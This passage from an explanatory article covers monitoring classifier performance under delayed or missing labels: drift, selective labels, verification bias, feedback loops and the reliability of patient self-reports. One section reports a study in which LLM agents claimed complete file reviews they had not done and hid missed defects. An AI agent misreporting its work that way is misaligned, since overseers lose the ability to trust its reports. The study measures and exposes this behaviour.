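|---|---|---|
| Assume that nothing has changed since 2016 | 1.62 | 2.53 |
| Calibrated confidence, not reweighted | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| 2016 labels, reweighted to match the new inputs | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.90 |

If performance had been perfectly stable, assuming no change would still have scored about 0.8 by chance, so 0.97 is close to the best possible. For a model with 80% accuracy, a score of 0.97 means the estimate is typically off by about 0.9 percentage points. Most of the improvement comes from using calibrated confidence at all, and the reweighting adds a little. Several of the paper's authors work for NannyML, a company that makes monitoring software, but the simpler method in the second row is also theirs.

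These were yes-or-no predictions from tables of data, one or two years after the labelled period. Text or images would need a different kind of classifier in the first step. PAPE also can't handle inputs unlike anything in the old data. If the company starts serving a new country, it has no labelled payments from there to reweight. Kivimäki and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the inputs separately for such cases.

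### When the correct answers change

PAPE can't correct for concept drift, where the correct answers for the same inputs change. Suppose thieves learn to imitate ordinary purchases, and fraud among the 8,000 safest-looking payments rises from 0.5% to 3%. These payments now include 240 frauds instead of 40, and the overall error rate doubles to 4%. If the payments look the same as before, the model gives them the same scores, and the confidence-based estimate stays at 2%.

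No method that uses only the inputs and the model's outputs can distinguish a 2% error rate from a 4% one when those data are the same in both cases. Some real changes also alter the inputs slightly, and a monitor may detect those, but fraudsters have good reason to avoid leaving such traces.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) examines how long an organisation can rely on indirect evidence while it waits for labels. The paper rates the available evidence on how complete, fresh, reliable and representative it is, and combines these ratings with signals that need no labels, such as changes in the model's scores. Solozobov tested the approach on about 590,000 transactions from a public fraud dataset, with artificial changes and waiting periods of 30 to 180 days. The combined signals detected every covariate shift and every mixture of changes, but never detected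 concept drift that left the inputs unchanged.

The evidence score fell from day to day even when nothing had changed, because the labels were getting older. By day 60 it was 0.418 with no drift and 0.242 with concept drift. The paper leaves each organisation to work out which score is too low to act on. An explicit score may still improve on common practice. Many financial firms raise an alarm when an index of how far their data have moved exceeds 0.2, a rule of thumb with an unknown error rate.

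An operator can at least find out in advance which changes would make a classifier perform worse. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, by Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), fits a causal model to existing data, strengthens or weakens one relationship at a time, and generates artificial test cases. The result is a breaking point, such as a 35% weakening of one relationship, beyond which the classifier's performance drops below an acceptable level. The simulation depends on a correct causal model, and it can't show whether the change is happening. Here, it would mainly help the operator choose which cases to label first.

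### Alarms without labels

Detecting a rise in the error rate is easier than estimating the rate itself. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues train a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors. They use labelled data to set a threshold for the predicted error, chosen so that at least 80% of the cases above it actually have large errors. After deployment, they track the share of cases above the threshold with a confidence sequence, and raise an alarm when that share is clearly higher than before.

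The second model can be quite poor, because it only has to rank most cases in roughly the right order. In tests on four datasets, Amoukou and colleagues left certain groups out of the training data and brought them back gradually after deployment. The alarm caught 83% of the harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors caught 67% of the changes, and 41% of its alarms were false.

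Changes that nobody had designed were harder to catch. Amoukou and colleagues trained a model for each US state to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and applied it to other states and later years. The alarm was false only 2% of the time, but it caught just 48% of the harmful changes. An operator should therefore take such an alarm seriously, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that no harmful change has occurred.

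The guarantee against false alarms also requires that the share of cases flagged by mistake not rise after deployment. In the experiments, this held only about half the time. The violations were small, often less than 1% of all cases, but if an operator is monitoring a 2% error rate, 1% is half of that rate.

### Combining confidence with early labels

The company can test the confidence-based estimate against its first few disputes. If 2% of the 10,000 payments are fraudulent, it should have about 41 disputes after 10 days. If thieves have doubled the rate to 4%, it will have about 83, far more than chance could explain at the 2% rate. No label-free method can detect this change, but the disputes make it obvious within 10 days, when only a fifth of the labels have arrived.

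A faster dispute process could also produce 83 disputes, so the company still has to find out whether the error rate or the speed of disputes has changed. It could phone a random sample of customers and ask whether they made the payment. This audit checks both the delay correction and the confidence-based estimate, because it doesn't depend on how quickly customers complain or how well the model is calibrated.

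Prati and de Faria keep a running total that counts each case using the model's calibrated probabilities until its label arrives, and then using the label. The total's bias depends on the calibration error for the cases still awaiting labels. On real data, the correction recovered the true recall in some settings but only partly corrected precision, specificity and F1.

The company would have to adapt this method, because its customers never confirm that a payment was genuine. Of the 500 payments with an 83% chance of being genuine, 85 are fraudulent, and customers have disputed 64 of those after 60 days. Going 60 days without a dispute is evidence that a payment is genuine. Putting q = 17% and S(60) = 0.25 into the formula for w therefore lowers the probability of fraud for each of the other 436 payments to 4.9%, which adds 21 frauds and gives the correct total of 85. Leaving the probability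 at 17% would add 74 and give a total of 138.

### How honestly language models report their own errors

Confidence-based estimation is harder with language models. A classifier produces a probability with each prediction, but a language model produces text, and its confidence depends on how one asks for it. One can prompt the model for a percentage, or ask it whether its answer is correct and read off the probability it gives to the word "True". Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* that the second method is consistently better calibrated, while stated percentages are systematically too high. They used the probabilities from the second method to retrain four small models as questions came in, without labels, and cut the calibration error by 56% to 78%.

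Calibration also tends to get worse when the questions change. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests models in a different language from the one used for calibration. Confidence based on the probabilities of the words in the answer had an average calibration error of 0.14, which the paper's method reduced to 0.08. That may be good enough for deciding which answers a person should check, but an estimated error rate could still be wrong by as much as eight percentage points.

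Some changes in the data are much worse. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes a probe that uses the internal state of a video model to predict whether the model has seen enough of a clip to answer a question. The probe's calibration error was between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar data and 0.81 on an outside benchmark. On the new data, it was right 14% of the time with the old decision threshold and 87% of the time with a threshold chosen for that data. The probe's output therefore still contained useful information, but finding the right threshold required labels.

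AI agents also report on their work in plain words, for instance by saying they have finished a task. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared such reports with logs of the agents' actions. They asked agents based on twelve models to review sets of files, such as a software repository or a collection of mathematical proofs, and to say how they had scoped the review. Each set fitted into the model's working memory. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else.

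The agents failed to open every file in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 68%. They reported this in only 152 of those runs, claimed a complete review in 409, and didn't mention the gap in 213. An estimate based on the agents' reports would therefore have put the share of incomplete reviews at 13%. The false claims also concealed real failures, because agents that made them missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

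Multiplying the reported rate by five would roughly correct the overall figure but not the rates for individual models, because they differed so much in how often they reported their incomplete reviews. Claude Opus 5 left 61 of its 100 reviews incomplete and reported this in 25. GPT-5.6-luna left 78 incomplete and reported this in three. Claude's self-reported failure rate was therefore about eight times as high as GPT's, although its actual rate was lower.

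These results come from five artificial tasks, and an automatic judge decided what each report claimed. But the problem also occurs in ordinary use. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 23% of episodes of misaligned behaviour.

The operator can check for this kind of error without waiting for labels or trusting the agent, because the operator's own logs show immediately which files the agent opened. It can check every run this way with little effort. The logs can't show whether the agent understood what it read, so the operator still needs other labels to estimate how often the reviews are wrong.

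## What if the system's own decisions determine which cases get labelled?

When the payments company's model blocks a payment, the company never learns whether that payment was genuine. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical diagnosis, credit, financial auditing, hiring and content moderation.

A decision can also change the outcome. If a model correctly flags a patient as high-risk and doctors' treatment keeps the patient well, the warning looks like a false alarm.

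### Decisions that hide the outcome

Labels can be missing for the cases a system flags or for the cases it doesn't. Radiologists follow up the scans that a model flags but rarely reread the others, so a hospital knows the model's precision but not how many tumours the model missed. A lender, by contrast, sees which approved borrowers default but not whether the applicants it refused as too risky would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent a credit model's accuracy for all applicants.

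Doctors have long called the medical version of this problem verification bias. Suppose a model reads scans from 10,000 patients and flags 1,000 of them. Doctors check all the flagged patients and find 400 ill. They also check 450 of the 9,000 unflagged patients and find five ill. Among the checked patients, the model flagged 400 of the 405 who were ill, an apparent sensitivity of 99%.

That figure is too high because doctors checked every flagged patient but only one in 20 of the rest. Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It applies the illness rate among the checked patients in each group to everyone in that group:

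| | Patients | Checked | Ill among checked | Estimated ill in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Unflagged | 9,000 | 450 | 5 | 9,000 × 5/450 = 100 |

The corrected sensitivity is 400/(400 + 100), or 80%. The correction also raises specificity from 43% to 94%, because most healthy patients were in the group that doctors rarely checked. Precision stays at 40%, since it depends only on flagged patients.

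The 80% sensitivity estimate depends heavily on the five ill patients among the 450. An exact 95% interval for the illness rate, 5 in 450, gives between roughly 30 and 230 missed patients and a sensitivity between 63% and 93%.

*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) applies the method to a heart scan that 2,688 patients received. Only 471 of them had coronary angiography, the invasive test that settles the diagnosis. Of the patients with a positive scan, 30% had angiography, compared with 3% of those with a negative scan. The correction lowers the scan's estimated sensitivity from 97.5% to 81.9%, with an interval from 68% to 93%, and raises its estimated specificity from 14% to 59%.

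### When doctors check the patients who look ill

The Begg–Greenes correction assumes that whether a patient gets checked depends only on the flag. If checking also depends on something in the records, such as age, the analyst can apply the correction within each age group. Arifin and Yusof did this for the heart scan, and its estimated sensitivity rose to 84.0%.

The correction fails when doctors choose patients for reasons that nobody recorded. If they checked unflagged patients who looked unwell, the 450 they checked would be more likely to be ill than the other 8,550, and the estimate of 100 missed patients would be too high. If an ill patient without a flag was twice as likely to be checked as a healthy one, the model missed about 50 patients and its sensitivity is 89%. If ill patients were half as likely to be checked, perhaps because they were too frail for the test, the model missed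 about 198 and its sensitivity is 67%.

Doctors can't estimate this ratio from the data, because the data contain no diagnoses for the unchecked patients. Arifin and Yusof describe Zhou's method for calculating sensitivity over a range of plausible ratios. If doctors think the ratio lies between one and two, for example, they can report a sensitivity of 80% to 89%, before allowing for sampling error.

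Doctors' choices about whom to test can even lead a model to treat a normal result as a warning sign. Suppose 2% of patients have a heart condition that never shows on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. When the ECG looks normal, doctors test half of the patients with the condition, because of their chest pain or blood results, but only 2% of the others. About 34% of the tested patients with normal ECGs then have the condition. When the ECG looks abnormal, doctors test 90% of the patients with the condition and 60% of the others, so only about 3% of those tested have it. A model trained on tested patients can therefore learn to predict a higher risk for patients with normal ECGs.

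Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found signs of this in emergency-department data. They trained three ECG models to predict who would need a stent or bypass surgery, using data from patients who had undergone cardiac catheterization. Each model's score was the probability that it ranked a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored 0.74 to 0.77 among catheterized patients. Among untested patients, they scored only 0.38 to 0.48 at predicting death, heart attack and other major cardiac events within 30 days.

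The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because nobody knew which untested patients needed a stent. But the change of outcome probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Among untested patients, models trained on conditions that show on an ECG scored 0.68 to 0.71 on the same 30-day events, while one trained on unstable angina, which often doesn't show, scored 0.31. A hospital that evaluated the first three models only on catheterized patients wouldn't have known that they might rank everyone else worse than chance.

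### Worst-case bounds

An operator who can't defend any assumption about the unchecked cases can still calculate the lowest and highest possible error rates. If doctors had checked none of the 9,000 unflagged patients, the number of missed patients could be anything from 0 to 9,000. The model's sensitivity would then be between about 4% (400/9,400) and 100%.

Checking 450 of the patients the model cleared hardly narrows the estimate of its sensitivity if nobody knows how the doctors chose them. The doctors found five ill patients, so the model missed at least five, and at most 8,555 if every unchecked patient was ill. Its sensitivity therefore lies between 4% and 99%. If the doctors had drawn the same 450 at random, the interval would be 63% to 93%.

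Outside information can narrow the bounds. If a population survey shows that at most 8% of such patients are ill, the 10,000 include at most 800 ill patients. The model then missed no more than 400, and its sensitivity is at least 50%.

Lenders can narrow the bounds by comparing loan officers. Suppose a strict officer approves 60% of applicants, and 3% of those default. If the bank lent to everyone, the default rate would be between 1.8% (if every refused applicant would have repaid) and 41.8% (if none would have). A lenient officer approves 90%, and 5% of those default, which gives a range of 4.5% to 14.5%. If chance decides which officer an applicant gets, both ranges describe the same population, so the bank can use the narrower one. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) builds on this idea, since a case that goes unlabelled under one decision-maker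 might have received a label under another. The method can't help with applicants whom every officer would refuse.

### Guessing the missing labels or paying for them

Lenders often fill in the missing outcomes for refused applicants with predictions from a model fitted to approved borrowers, a practice called reject inference. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) uses a version of this, but notes that the data don't determine the average error without further assumptions. The main assumption is that a refused applicant would have behaved like an approved one with the same recorded characteristics. This may be wrong if a loan officer refused someone for a reason that wasn't recorded, such as a worrying interview.

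Weighting can't correct for applicants who had no chance of approval, such as those below a lender's minimum score. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections for selection bias often fail for selective labels even when no factors are hidden. They propose adding labels where experts consistently make the same decision. This is reasonable if the experts agree because they are right, but it would also preserve a prejudice they all share.

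Another option is to ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological patients whose treatment made it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered. It uses ordinary accuracy measures where the outcome is certain and doctors' judgements elsewhere. Those judgements are informed guesses, so a model may score well against them only because it reproduces the doctors' pessimism.

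The most reliable remedy is to obtain real outcomes for a random sample of the cases that would otherwise go unlabelled. Prati and de Faria tested this on 284,807 card transactions with known labels. They simulated a company that learns the outcome of every transaction its model approves but investigates only a random 10% of those the model flags. The resulting data included every fraud the model missed but only a tenth of those it caught, so recall calculated directly from the data was 43 percentage points too low on average. Counting each investigated transaction ten times reduced the average error to half a percentage point.

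Filling in the missing labels with the model's own scores was less reliable. With calibrated scores, estimated recall was one point too low when labels arrived immediately and 14 points too low when they arrived late. In one run, uncalibrated scores gave an estimated F1 of 0.95 when the true figure was 0.01, because the model had given high scores to the transactions it flagged and nearly all of those were genuine.

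The burden of random checks depends on the application. Rereading an unflagged scan takes a radiologist's time but doesn't hurt the patient, whereas angiography is invasive and carries risks. A lender has to make loans it expects to lose money on, and some of those borrowers may end up with debts they can't repay. If it approves 100 randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise have refused, 30 default, and each default costs $5,000, the labels cost $150,000 minus the interest from the other 70.

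### Predictions that change the outcome

Now suppose that the 1,000 flagged patients are healthy, that a model predicts they will fall ill, and that 400 of them would do so without treatment. Doctors treat 800 of them, chosen at random, and the treatment prevents three-quarters of the illnesses. Eighty of the treated patients and 80 of the untreated ones fall ill. The model's apparent precision is 160/1,000, or 16%, although 40% of its warnings were correct. A more effective treatment would lower the apparent precision further.

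The hospital could look only at the 200 flagged patients who went untreated. Eighty of them fell ill, which gives the correct precision of 40%. But this doesn't work for sensitivity, because leaving out treated patients removes only flagged people. If another 100 people fell ill among the 9,000 unflagged patients, all of them untreated, the sensitivity among untreated patients is 80/180, or 44%, when the true figure is 80%.

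For this reason, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, recommend tracking outcomes among patients with the same prediction. They use only untreated patients to estimate the risk that such patients would have without extra treatment. This works if either of two assumptions holds.

The first assumption, conditional exchangeability, is that treated and untreated patients with the same prediction would have been equally likely to fall ill without treatment. The hospital can also compare patients who match on other recorded factors that influence doctors' treatment decisions. The method fails if doctors pick out the sicker patients using something that isn't in the records.

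The second assumption allows for such choices as long as their effect stays constant. Suppose the true risk among patients with a certain prediction is 40%, but only 30% of the untreated ones fall ill, because doctors treat the sickest. If the rate among untreated patients later rises to 36% and the gap is still 10 points, the true risk has risen to 46%. The hospital doesn't know the true risk at either time, but it can detect the six-point rise.

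Feng and colleagues use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, to detect such changes. In its simplest form, the monitor subtracts the expected risk from each untreated patient's outcome (1 if they fell ill and 0 if not) and adds up the differences. It calculates this sum from every possible starting date, since nobody knows when a change began, and raises an alarm if the largest sum exceeds a limit. Feng and colleagues use simulated outcomes to set the limit so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate. If the hospital keeps retraining the model, it has to use different patients for retraining and monitoring.

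In simulations, doctors' trust in the model could delay the alarm. When the model deteriorated mainly for high-risk patients and doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, very few of the affected patients remained untreated. Detection therefore took much longer. Trust made little difference when risks changed equally at both ends of the scale.

Feng and colleagues also broke the second assumption by having doctors rely more on an unrecorded risk factor. When this shift coincided with the model's deterioration, the power to detect the deterioration fell by 30%. They consider that timing unlikely, because doctors would have to know exactly when the model got worse. But doctors who notice bad predictions may well soon start to trust their own judgement more, and the earlier doctors changed their behaviour, the longer detection was delayed.

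They then applied the method to past records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco. A model trained on data up to May 2019 predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery. Patients counted as treated if they received at least two anti-nausea drugs. Monitoring began in December 2019. The alarm went off in late 2020, and the chart suggested that the change had started in May 2020. A second version of the model, retrained after every 10 patients, raised no alarm.

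The covid-19 pandemic makes a real change plausible, but the alarm is weak evidence that the model itself had deteriorated. Feng and colleagues had set the false alarm rate at 20% and relied on the first assumption. One possible explanation they give is that the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. That could have affected which patients remained untreated, or how much help patients given only one drug received, even if the model was as good as before.

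### Choosing what to monitor

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares several monitors for a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors can respond to a high predicted risk by booking a follow-up appointment. Each monitor tracked how often predictions were correct overall, how often they were correct in chosen groups of patients, or whether the predicted risks were overconfident in any group. Feng and colleagues tested each monitor on ordinary hospital data and on data in which appointments were assigned partly at random.

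The first two approaches need an estimate of how likely each patient was to receive the treatment they got, so that patients who received an unlikely treatment can count for more. With ordinary data, making this estimate requires first studying how doctors use the model. The estimate also becomes unstable when doctors nearly always follow the model's advice. For example, a patient who went without an appointment, but had only a 2% chance of doing so, counts as 50 patients. The check for overconfidence doesn't need these weights, though with ordinary data it still assumes that the records contain the reasons for the doctors' choices.

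In 12 simulated settings, the check for overconfidence was consistently the best at detecting problems among the methods that accounted for treatment. A monitor that ignored treatment was sometimes the fastest, partly because its measured precision had already fallen when doctors started using the model, before anything went wrong. In other settings it was among the slowest.

Randomising treatment sped up detection when risks changed for patients with follow-up appointments, because it produced more such patients. It slowed detection when risks changed for patients without appointments, because ordinary practice already supplied plenty of them. It made little difference to the overconfidence check. A hospital with good records may therefore not need to randomise, although these simulations assumed that the records were good enough.

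### Testing whether predictions alter outcomes

An operator may not know whether its predictions change outcomes at all. Comparing flagged with unflagged people can't settle this, because a useful model flags people who were already at higher risk. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random and testing whether the two groups have different outcomes. If the outcome rates add up to s and differ by d, they estimate that each group needs about

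3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2d²)

people for a test at the 5% level. Suppose 5% of patients fall ill without a warning and 2% with one. The formula gives 288 patients per group. If warnings only reduce the rate to 4.5%, it gives about 13,900. At these sizes the test would detect the effect only about half the time, and an 80% chance requires roughly twice as many patients.

Gower-Winter and Krempl found no dataset designed for this question, so they used records from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended clothes on the page at random. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's data but had no detectable effect in the women's. Even in the men's data, tests on samples of 100,000 detected the effect only 52% of the time, because clicks were rare and the effect was tiny. Small effects are therefore hard to find, but this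 result may not carry over to predictions such as a doctor's warning, which is quite different from a position on a web page.

A negative result also doesn't prove that predictions are harmless. If a warning helps some patients and harms as many others, the two groups being compared can have the same overall rate. In lending, charging risky borrowers more interest can push them into default, and refusing them a loan means the lender never learns whether they would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models both effects and calls using only the accepted cases a naive solution.

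Random predictions would be hard to justify in a hospital, since doctors would receive warnings about patients with no sign of risk. Withholding a random share of the system's real alerts is less drastic. If the hospital withholds 50 of its 1,000 alerts and doctors treat none of those patients, about 20 fall ill, compared with eight if the doctors had seen the alerts, so about 12 of the illnesses were avoidable. The hospital gets an estimated precision of 40%, with an interval from 28% to 54%. In practice doctors would spot some of these patients themselves, so fewer would fall ill, and the estimate would describe the risk under usual care.

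Whether a hospital can acceptably withhold an alert at random depends on how much doctors already know about the alert's benefits. Feng and colleagues (2022) cite evidence that a sepsis alert called TREWS reduced organ failure and in-hospital deaths, so doing so with TREWS would be hard to defend. A hospital has a better case for randomising an unproven alert, or for randomising only near the threshold, where it is unclear whether a patient needs treatment. But it can learn little from borderline patients about those with the highest predicted risk, whom doctors are least likely to leave untreated.

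## How complete and accurate are people's reports of their own events?

Labels can also be missing because the people who could supply them don't do so. The earlier example used an invented figure of 5% for the share of the assistant's serious errors that users reported. To measure a real reporting rate, researchers need a second record of the same events that doesn't depend on anyone's report. Mobile health researchers often have one. For example, a patient keeps a seizure diary while an implant records brain activity, or a smoker logs cigarettes while a watch records arm movements. Comparing the two records shows how many events people leave out and how many of their reports match nothing on the sensor.

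### Asking people during the day

Much of this research uses ecological momentary assessment (EMA), in which people answer short questions several times a day as they go about their lives. *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Stone, Schneider and Smyth, 2022) traces the method to the early 1970s. EMA is mainly meant to reduce memory errors by asking people about the present moment rather than, say, the past week.

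Researchers can prompt people for reports at fixed or random times, or people can report events as they happen. Random prompts work like a random audit. If people answer nearly all of them, the share of answers that mention sitting estimates the share of time they spend sitting. But random prompts nearly always miss brief, rare events. With five prompts in 16 waking hours, the chance that one arrives during a two-minute seizure is 5 × 2/960, or about 1%. Researchers who want to count seizures or cigarettes therefore usually ask people to report each one.

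Such reports can go wrong in several ways.

- Omission: the person knows about the event but doesn't report it, perhaps because they forget or are tired of reporting.
- Unawareness: the person never knew about the event. In *Feasibility of continuous glucose monitoring in an acute geriatric unit*, sensors on 52 older hospital patients recorded 61 episodes of low blood sugar, none of which caused symptoms.
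- False report: the person reports an event that didn't happen, for instance by mistaking a panic attack for a seizure.
- Wrong timing: the event happened, but at a different time. An analyst who matches reports to sensor data by time may count this as both an omission and a false report.
- Reactivity: reporting changes the behaviour. A smoker who has to log every cigarette may smoke fewer. A sensor can't reveal this on its own, because it records the changed behaviour too.

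### Seizures recorded by an implant

Viana, Duun‐Henriksen and colleagues (2025), in *Real‐world epilepsy monitoring with ultra‐long‐term subcutaneous electroencephalography*, followed 10 adults in London whose epilepsy had not responded well to treatment. An electrode under the scalp behind one ear recorded each patient's brain's electrical activity (an electroencephalogram, or EEG). The patients wore the external recorder for a median of 18.8 hours a day over about 14 months, producing 71,984 hours of recordings in total. They also logged their seizures in a phone app.

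| | Seizure on the implant | No seizure on the implant |
|---|---|---|
| Diary entry | 366 | 140 |
| No diary entry | 388 | – |

The implants recorded 754 seizures, and the patients reported 49% of them in their diaries. They left out three of the 10 convulsive seizures. Of the 506 diary entries made while the recorder was on, 28% matched no recorded seizure, so the diaries' precision was 72%. Comparing only the totals would make the diaries look better than they were. The 506 entries equal 67% of the 754 recorded seizures because false reports offset some of the omissions.

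The patients differed enormously. Agreement between diary and implant, measured by F1 (where 1 is perfect), was 0.58 overall and ranged from 0.06 to 0.97 between patients. (The 0.06 is puzzling, because the paper assigns it to a patient with no recorded seizures, and any score above zero requires at least one match.)

Omissions also distorted the pattern of seizures over time. One patient's diary suggested a strong daily rhythm, but the implant data showed no significant rhythm. The patient had failed to report many nighttime seizures. When several seizures came close together, patients often reported only one.

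### How good the reference labels are

The search that found the 754 seizures could have missed some. Software flagged possible seizures, and reviewers checked each flag. They also read the two hours before and after every diary entry, plus a random 10% of the recording. If the software caught less than 80% of a patient's seizures, they read that patient's entire recording.

This search finds reported seizures more reliably than unreported ones. Suppose a patient has 100 seizures and reports 40, and the software catches 80% of both kinds. The reviewers find all 40 reported seizures, because they look around every entry. The software finds 48 of the 60 unreported ones, and the random sample finds about one of the remaining 12. The reporting rate then appears to be 40/89, or 45%, instead of 40%. Giving a weight of ten to each seizure found only in the random sample would correct this on average.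 The real patients may therefore have reported somewhat less than 49% of their seizures.

The diaries' precision, by contrast, may be higher than measured. The implant recorded from one side of the head through two channels, so it could miss seizures that started elsewhere. Patients described 95 of the 140 unmatched entries as seizures during which they stayed aware, a type that even a full set of scalp electrodes often misses. If all 95 were real, precision would rise to 91%. The reporting rate would rise only to 54%, and counting any unreported seizures that the implant also missed would lower it.

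The result also depends on the matching rule, which counted an entry as a match if it fell within two hours of a seizure. If someone recorded a 3 a.m. seizure as happening at breakfast, the rule would count one omission and one false report. Some matches could also be coincidences. The patient with the most seizures had one every 14 hours of recording on average. If that patient's seizures came at random times, an entry made at an arbitrary moment would match one about a quarter of the time. For the group as a whole, the chance is only about 4%.

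Ten patients are also too few to give a reliable average for people with epilepsy. All of them had reported more than 20 seizures a year in a diary before joining, and the study excluded people with a diagnosed condition that mimics seizures. Viana and colleagues didn't measure how often the reviewers agreed with each other. But other researchers have found similar reporting rates. In *Feasibility and signal quality of the Minder® implantable continuous EEG monitoring® system*, which tested a different implant, 14 of 26 seizures had no diary entry.

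### High precision with many omissions

*High precision in epileptic seizure self-reporting with an app diary* (Zabler, Swinnen and colleagues, 2024) reports a result that sounds more favourable. The patients were in hospitals in Germany and Belgium, where video and scalp EEG provided a better reference than a two-channel implant. Each patient chose between an app and a paper diary.

| Diary | Precision | Reporting rate |
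|---|---|---|
| App, in hospital (Zabler and colleagues) | 86% | 59% |
| Paper, in hospital (Zabler and colleagues) | 67% | 60% |
| App, at home (Viana and colleagues) | 72% | 49% |

App users' entries were usually correct, but the users left out four in ten of their seizures. Someone who has ten seizures and makes only one report, which is correct, has a precision of 100% and a reporting rate of 10%.

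The hospital figures also leave out some of the worst reporters, because they cover only the 58 patients who had at least one seizure and made at least one diary entry. Another 23 had seizures and reported none, and eight made only false reports. Including these patients lowers the app's precision to 80% and its reporting rate to 49%. The comparison between app and paper diaries doesn't prove that an app makes people more accurate, because patients chose their own diaries and six paper users made most of the paper group's false reports.

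To estimate the number of events, an analyst needs both precision and the reporting rate:

events = reports × precision / reporting rate

The app users in the table made 77 entries, which gives 77 × 0.857/0.589 = 112 seizures, or 1.45 per entry. Paper users reported almost the same share of their seizures, but a larger share of their entries were false, so they had only 1.12 seizures per entry. Applying the app users' ratio to the paper users would overestimate their seizures by about 30%.

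A correction that works for a group can still fail for individual members. Pizarro, O'Sullivan and Walker (2023), in *How accurately do adult patients report their absence seizures?*, studied absence seizures, which are brief lapses of awareness. Only 24% of 759 reports matched a seizure on the EEG. The 22 patients under video observation reported 26% of their absence seizures. Ten of them over-reported, nine under-reported, one did both and two were accurate. Multiplying every patient's count by the same number would move either the over-reporters' or the under-reporters' counts further from the true number.

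### Cigarettes and light activity

Seizures are hard to report because they can impair awareness and memory, but smokers generally know when they are smoking. In *Detecting Smoking Events Using Accelerometer Data Collected Via Smartwatch Technology* (2017), Cole, Anshari and colleagues had 10 smokers wear a smartwatch for 12 hours spread over three days and log the start and end of each cigarette on a phone.

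Cole and colleagues give the accuracy of self-report as 78%, but this is the share of log entries that had both a start and an end time (96 of 123). In the watch data, they found six clear smoking sessions that nobody had logged and two logged sessions with no sign of smoking. Subtracting these eight from the 96 leaves 88 of 123, which they report as 71%.

The smokers logged roughly 94% of their cigarettes, if the watch's software was equally good at detecting logged and unlogged sessions. It detected 100 of the logged sessions and the six unlogged ones, and 100/106 is about 94%. Neither of the earlier figures measures this share. The rate is probably close to the best achievable, because the participants were paid, knew that the watch was recording, and had to keep the log for only 12 hours. People who would rather conceal their smoking would report less. The logged times were also inaccurate.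 The average session lasted eight minutes according to the logs and five according to the watch, partly because filling in the form took time.

The gaps are much larger for activities that people hardly notice. In *From Verbal Reports to Personalized Activity Trackers*, Khayami, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 13 adults aged 61 to 90 to wear a motion sensor on the thigh for a week. The participants described their activities to a smartwatch, either when they chose to or in response to hourly prompts. Explicit reports matched only 4% of the slow walking that the sensor recorded and 7% of the standing. People reported more cycling and running than the sensor detected.

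Wording explains part of this gap. Someone who reports an hour of gardening has probably been standing and walking slowly, but doesn't mention either. When Khayami and colleagues also accepted such descriptions, they could confirm 37% of the slow walking and 31% of the standing. The sensor also made mistakes, and seems to have classified people sitting on high kitchen stools as standing.

### Answering a prompt is not reporting an event

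Participants in this study answered 98.4% of their prompts. Researchers often use this share, called compliance, to judge the quality of EMA data. But high compliance doesn't guarantee a high reporting rate, because people can answer every prompt and still leave out events they didn't notice, forgot or thought too trivial to mention.

Compliance in ecological momentary assessment (EMA) studies averages around 80%. *Compliance With Mobile Ecological Momentary Assessment of Self-Reported Health-Related Behaviors* (Williams, Lewthwaite and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis of studies published between 2006 and 2016, found an average of 82% among adults. *Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment Among Patients With Cancer* (Ma, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found an average of 79%. It also estimated that compliance in a new, similar study could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 93%, so the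 average is a poor predictor of compliance in any one study.

Compliance may also be falling. *Readdressing the Ongoing Challenge of Missing Data in Youth Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Drexl, Ralisa and colleagues, 2025) found average compliance of 72% among children and adolescents, down from 78% in an earlier meta-analysis. Compliance declined by about 0.8 percentage points with each year of publication, although publication year explained only 4% of the variation between studies.

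These averages leave out everyone who declined to take part. In the youth studies, 67% of those invited agreed to join. If they answered 72% of their prompts, the researchers would have reports for roughly 48% of the moments they meant to sample.

Compliance figures are also hard to compare because studies use different denominators. A watch with a flat battery delivers no prompts, so a study can have a high response rate among delivered prompts and still miss much of the day. Only 22 of the 105 adult datasets in the 2021 meta-analysis included the number of prompts delivered.

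### Does silence depend on what is happening?

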